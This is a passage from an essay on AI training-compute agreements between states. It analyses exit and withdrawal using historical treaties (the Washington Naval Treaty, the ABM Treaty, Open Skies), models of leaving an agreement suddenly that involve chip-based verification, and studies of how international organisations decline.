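| An outsider catches up, so the regime cuts the yearly risk by 0.8 points instead of 1 | −15 | 0 |
| Better algorithms lower the risk cut to 0.6 points and both forgone gains by a quarter | −2.5 | −1 |
| A new government in the leading state believes the risk cut is only 0.5 points | −45 | +16 |
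| New evidence persuades both states that the risk cut is 1.5 points | +55 | +56 |

Better algorithms make a compute cap less restrictive, because developers can do more below it, but also less protective. In this case the protection shrinks faster than the burden, so both states end up losing. Better algorithms could also change which state benefits more from the cap, since a follower with better researchers might overtake the leader without exceeding it.

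The leader's margin of 5 disappears if its estimate of the risk reduction falls by 0.05 points. Negotiators who offer a reluctant state the least it will accept therefore save money, but a small change could then end the regime.

### Japan and the naval ratio

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave Japan a smaller battle fleet than its rivals but gave it something in return. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) limits Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar ships, and Japan to 315,000. Some Japanese admirals wanted 70% of the American tonnage instead of 60%, a difference of 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

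In exchange, Japan's navy minister, Tomosaburo Kato, obtained a freeze on fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, an American fleet without forward bases to resupply it would have been weaker in a battle near Japan. The treaty also allowed all three governments to cut their naval budgets.

For about five years the members scrapped ships as the treaty required. But another admiral, Kanji Kato, had declared "war with America starts today!" when Japan accepted the ratio, and he formed a faction against it. In London in 1930 the three powers extended the limits to smaller warships. Japan was allowed almost 70% of American strength in these ships overall, but its strength in heavy cruisers would fall from 72% of America's in 1935 to a little over 60% in 1938, as the United States finished building the cruisers it was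 allowed.

Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi accepted these terms because he thought Japan could not win an arms race, and he needed the emperor's help to get them approved. An assassin shot him soon afterwards, and he died months later. Kanji Kato's faction gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of influential positions in the navy.

Japan's view of the treaty also changed because the United States began building up to its full allowance. Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, believed that Japan had based its naval policy on the assumption that the United States would never build up to treaty strength (Grew (1934), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*). While the United States was building few ships, Japan's actual ratio was better than 60%. Then President Roosevelt persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred new ships. In January 1936 a Japanese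 spokesman said that this building caused uneasiness and that the ratio was unfair, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Naval Policy* (1936). An AI limit could have the same problem if a state accepted a high ceiling for its rival because it didn't expect the rival to reach it.

The savings had also become less attractive. In the 1920s politicians thought cutting military spending would help their economies, but by the mid-1930s government spending, even on warships, seemed to help economies recover. Navies had become a measure of status, and Japan wanted the same limit as Britain and the United States.

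The treaty was to run until at least 31 December 1936, and would continue after that unless a member gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, wrote that his government had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none agreed. Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, pointed out that the limits still had two years to run, which left time to negotiate. Grew expected Japan to compromise in that time because about 47% of its budget already went to the army and navy, and it could hardly afford an arms race. Instead, Japanese delegates walked out of talks in London on 15 January 1936, and the limits lapsed at the end of the year.

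Japan's exit supports the argument that a state will leave a regime it believes is harming it, but it is much less clear that the regime was harming Japan. Fatton (2017) argues in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* that leaving was rational for the navy as an institution, but that the navy's view prevailed only because Japan's civilian leaders had too little control over the navy. Many Japanese concluded after the war that their country had prospered and grown in relative strength while the limits lasted.

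Britain and the United States also made little effort to save the regime. Both had other plans for their security, and Roosevelt sent an admiral and a diplomat to the last conference instead of cabinet members. The two countries might have kept Japan in by granting it equality, but Grew thought that would encourage Japanese expansion.

### The United States and missile defence

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against long-range missiles. Both sides agreed to remain vulnerable because a country that could block most of a counter-attack might be more willing to strike first, and its rival would respond by building more missiles.

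The ABM Treaty had no end date, but either side could leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001. The American note, included in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cited other countries and groups that were seeking weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles. The treaty did not bind them, but it limited American defences against them. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have the same weakness if a third country caught up.

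Leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty seemed to do the United States little harm at the time. Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, because Russian missiles could penetrate defences. Bush promised to reduce the American arsenal to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads (Bush, in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*). The two countries signed a treaty with those limits in May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect on 13 June.

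The harms came later and are harder to measure. Russia abandoned START II, a strategic nuclear weapons treaty that had never entered into force, the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, according to the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty/Russia Withdrawal from START II* (2002). In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to the loss of the ABM Treaty, though Russia might have wanted some of them anyway. By then the United States had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles. The ABM Treaty had allowed 100 at a single site, but not a defence of the whole country.

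Japan and the United States both left openly and gave the required notice. Better verification would not have stopped either of them, because inspectors can discourage a state from cheating in secret but can't prevent it from leaving.

### Open Skies without its two largest members

The ABM Treaty was a bargain between two powers, so it could not continue after the United States withdrew. The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, had 34 members. They could fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and photograph military sites, and had made more than 1,500 flights by 2020.

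The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, accusing Russia of violating it by restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass their photographs to Washington. Their answers did not satisfy Russia, which left in December 2021.

The other members kept the treaty in force and could still fly over each other. But its main purpose had been to let Russia and the West watch each other's forces, and most of the remaining members are allies or partners with little reason to fear each other. Keeping trained crews, common procedures and a treaty that either power could rejoin has some value, but it provides no information about what is happening at a Russian base.

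An AI training regime that the United States and China had left would probably not last even that long. Staying in Open Skies puts little burden on the remaining members and limits few of their military options. Members of a training regime would still have to obey the training cap, and in the invented example every remaining member loses once either frontier state leaves. They might keep a shared chip registry or incident reports, but they would have little reason to keep the cap.

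### How an AI agreement could end

Treaties differ a good deal in how long they last and how easily a member can leave.

| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | To the end of 1936, then until a member gave notice | Two years | Japan gave notice and the treaty ended for everyone |
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left and the treaty ended |
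| Open Skies | Unlimited | Six months | The United States and Russia left; the others continued |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, later extended indefinitely | Three months | North Korea announced its withdrawal; the others continued |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | Unlimited | One year, after an initial three | The United States left, rejoined and left again; the others continued |
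| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | Three months | No member has withdrawn |

Finke surveys these treaties except Open Skies, along with START, the Montreal Protocol and its parent convention, and the treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of the surveyed treaties specifies conditions that would show it had achieved its purpose and could end. Their exit clauses mostly cover states that want to withdraw before then. An AI agreement needs both end conditions and withdrawal rules, because most proposals would relax the limit once people knew how to develop advanced AI safely.

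Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limit by four criteria: how accurately they reflect the remaining danger, how easily members can verify them, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. He gives accuracy the most weight and precedent the least. No condition does well on all four. A fixed deadline is easy to verify, but the danger may remain after it passes. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness would reflect the danger better, but experts disagree on how to measure it. A period without AI incidents is poor evidence that relaxing the limit is safe, because models above the cap might be dangerous in new ways, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident.

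He recommends a first period of five years, during which the cap would apply and a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe disruption to society and AI that escapes control. If the members could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Five years is a short term for a treaty, but AI could change a great deal in that time. Without a cap, the largest training runs would be about 1,000 times larger by the end of the period if they kept doubling every six months. And if the computing needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, a run at the cap would by then achieve what had taken 243 times as much computing at the start. Each year, the cap could therefore hold the leader further below what it would otherwise have trained, while giving everyone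 less protection. Raising the cap would ease the restriction on the leader but reduce the protection further. Members would need the power to change the cap during the five years, and both frontier states would probably want a veto over any change.

Finke recommends that a state give four months' notice if extraordinary events require it to leave, which matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre. He has in mind a case where an outsider has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build. Four months is quite short for a treaty. About 72% of the 86 agreements in a study he cites have longer notice periods.

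The recommendation assumes that members cannot anticipate an outsider's purchases. A reliable chip registry would give them earlier warning, which would allow a longer notice period. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. International law would then make it hard for a member to leave without the others' consent.

The clause would be hard to limit to the case he describes. If it followed the ABM Treaty, a state that wanted to leave would decide what counted as an extraordinary event, so an American government that had come to think AI was safe could use it too. The other members would then have four months to prepare. A two-year notice period would give them longer, but a government that felt trapped might be more tempted to cheat in secret.

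### Could a member gain by leaving suddenly?

Whether a state benefits from suddenly leaving an agreement depends on how far ahead it can get before its rivals respond. Aarne and Petrie compare two agreements that rely on guarantees built into AI chips. In a verification agreement, the chips prove what they have computed but do not restrict it. In a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden computations, and all or most members must approve any change to the rules.

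A verification agreement is easy to leave, since a government could order its data centres to start a forbidden training run tomorrow. But its rival's chips are unrestricted too, so the rival can do the same as soon as it notices. Breaking the agreement first may therefore bring only a small lead. A ruleset agreement is harder to leave, because a state would have to build new chips without the restrictions, which would give the others time to react. However, if a state secretly found a way to disable the restrictions on its own chips, it could get much further ahead, because its rival's chips would still be restricted.

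Aarne and Petrie's model of racing also applies to a state deciding whether to break an agreement. With the same figures (winning worth 1.5 times as much as an equal agreement, and a 10% chance of catastrophe), the state would gain from breaking it only if moving first gave it more than a 74% chance of winning. If winning were worth 2, the threshold would drop to about 56%. Aarne and Petrie expect the chance of winning to stay fairly close to 50% under verification, but think it could be considerably higher if one side defeated the built-in rules. They therefore consider a verification agreement likely to be more stable, provided it actually addresses the danger.

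They also describe a risk they call compute overhang. A verification agreement leaves its members with a great deal of unrestricted computing power, so if it collapsed, they could all start forbidden training at once, which would make the race more dangerous. In the model, this danger also makes the agreement more stable because each state has more to fear from a collapse, but only if both governments believe the danger is real.

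The 50% figure makes sense for rivals that start level. But the United States has about seven times as much AI computing as China, so if it left openly and both resumed training, it would probably still be ahead. If it put its chance of winning at 80%, it would exceed the 74% threshold without hiding anything. Aarne and Petrie accept that a lead can change the result, and suggest that the country that is behind could offer concessions. Their argument also depends on fast detection, so it is less reassuring for an agreement signed soon, because inspectors using today's methods might not discover a forbidden run for months.

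### Do states leave as soon as they lose?

A state that loses a little each year may stay because leaving has its own cost. It might face sanctions or a worse reputation, and its rival would also be free of the limits. It may also hope to renegotiate the terms. As a rough rule, it stays if:

yearly loss × years until better terms are likely < cost of leaving

Suppose leaving would cost the leader a single payment of 20. If it were losing 5 a year, it would wait up to four years for better terms. If it were losing 45, as in the case of the new government, it would leave unless it expected better terms within about five months. (A government could instead count the cost of leaving when it works out whether it has a net loss. The claim that a net loss ends a regime would then be true almost by definition.)

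Reputation would be the main restraint on great powers in the AI agreement Finke describes, because he assumes that nobody can switch off another state's chips. He adds that reputation matters most if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other. The US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty suggests that this restraint can be weak, since Russia signed a new arms treaty with the United States within six months of receiving notice. But the United States left openly, under a clause both sides had accepted, and a state caught cheating would probably lose more trust.

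Research on international organisations covers more cases, though few resemble a limit on a military technology. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas studied 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945 and found about 200 withdrawals, fewer than one for every two organisations. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members or when other states had left. Both patterns fit Open Skies. Nationalism was not the main factor. The rarity of withdrawals suggests that states put up with many small disappointments, but nobody recorded how many members were losing on balance.

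International organisations die fairly often. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *Death of International Organizations*, found that more than a third of the organisations in a dataset going back to 1815 had ceased to exist, and that young ones were at greater risk. Julia Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classified about 52% of the international economic organisations she studied as alive, 10% as dead and 38% as "zombies", which still operated but made little progress towards their goals. Counting only the treaties that remain in force would therefore exaggerate how well regimes survive.

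States are unlikely to stay in an AI training regime out of habit in its first years, before it has trained staff, reliable procedures and a record of settling disputes. The hope of better terms could do more to keep them in. Japan's navy was unhappy from the start with the ratio of warships Japan was allowed under the Washington Naval Treaty, but Japan stayed for 12 years before giving notice and won a higher ratio for smaller ships in that time. Regular reviews would give a dissatisfied frontier state a reason to wait. However, the state could also use each review to threaten to leave, and its rival would have to decide each time how much to concede to keep it in.
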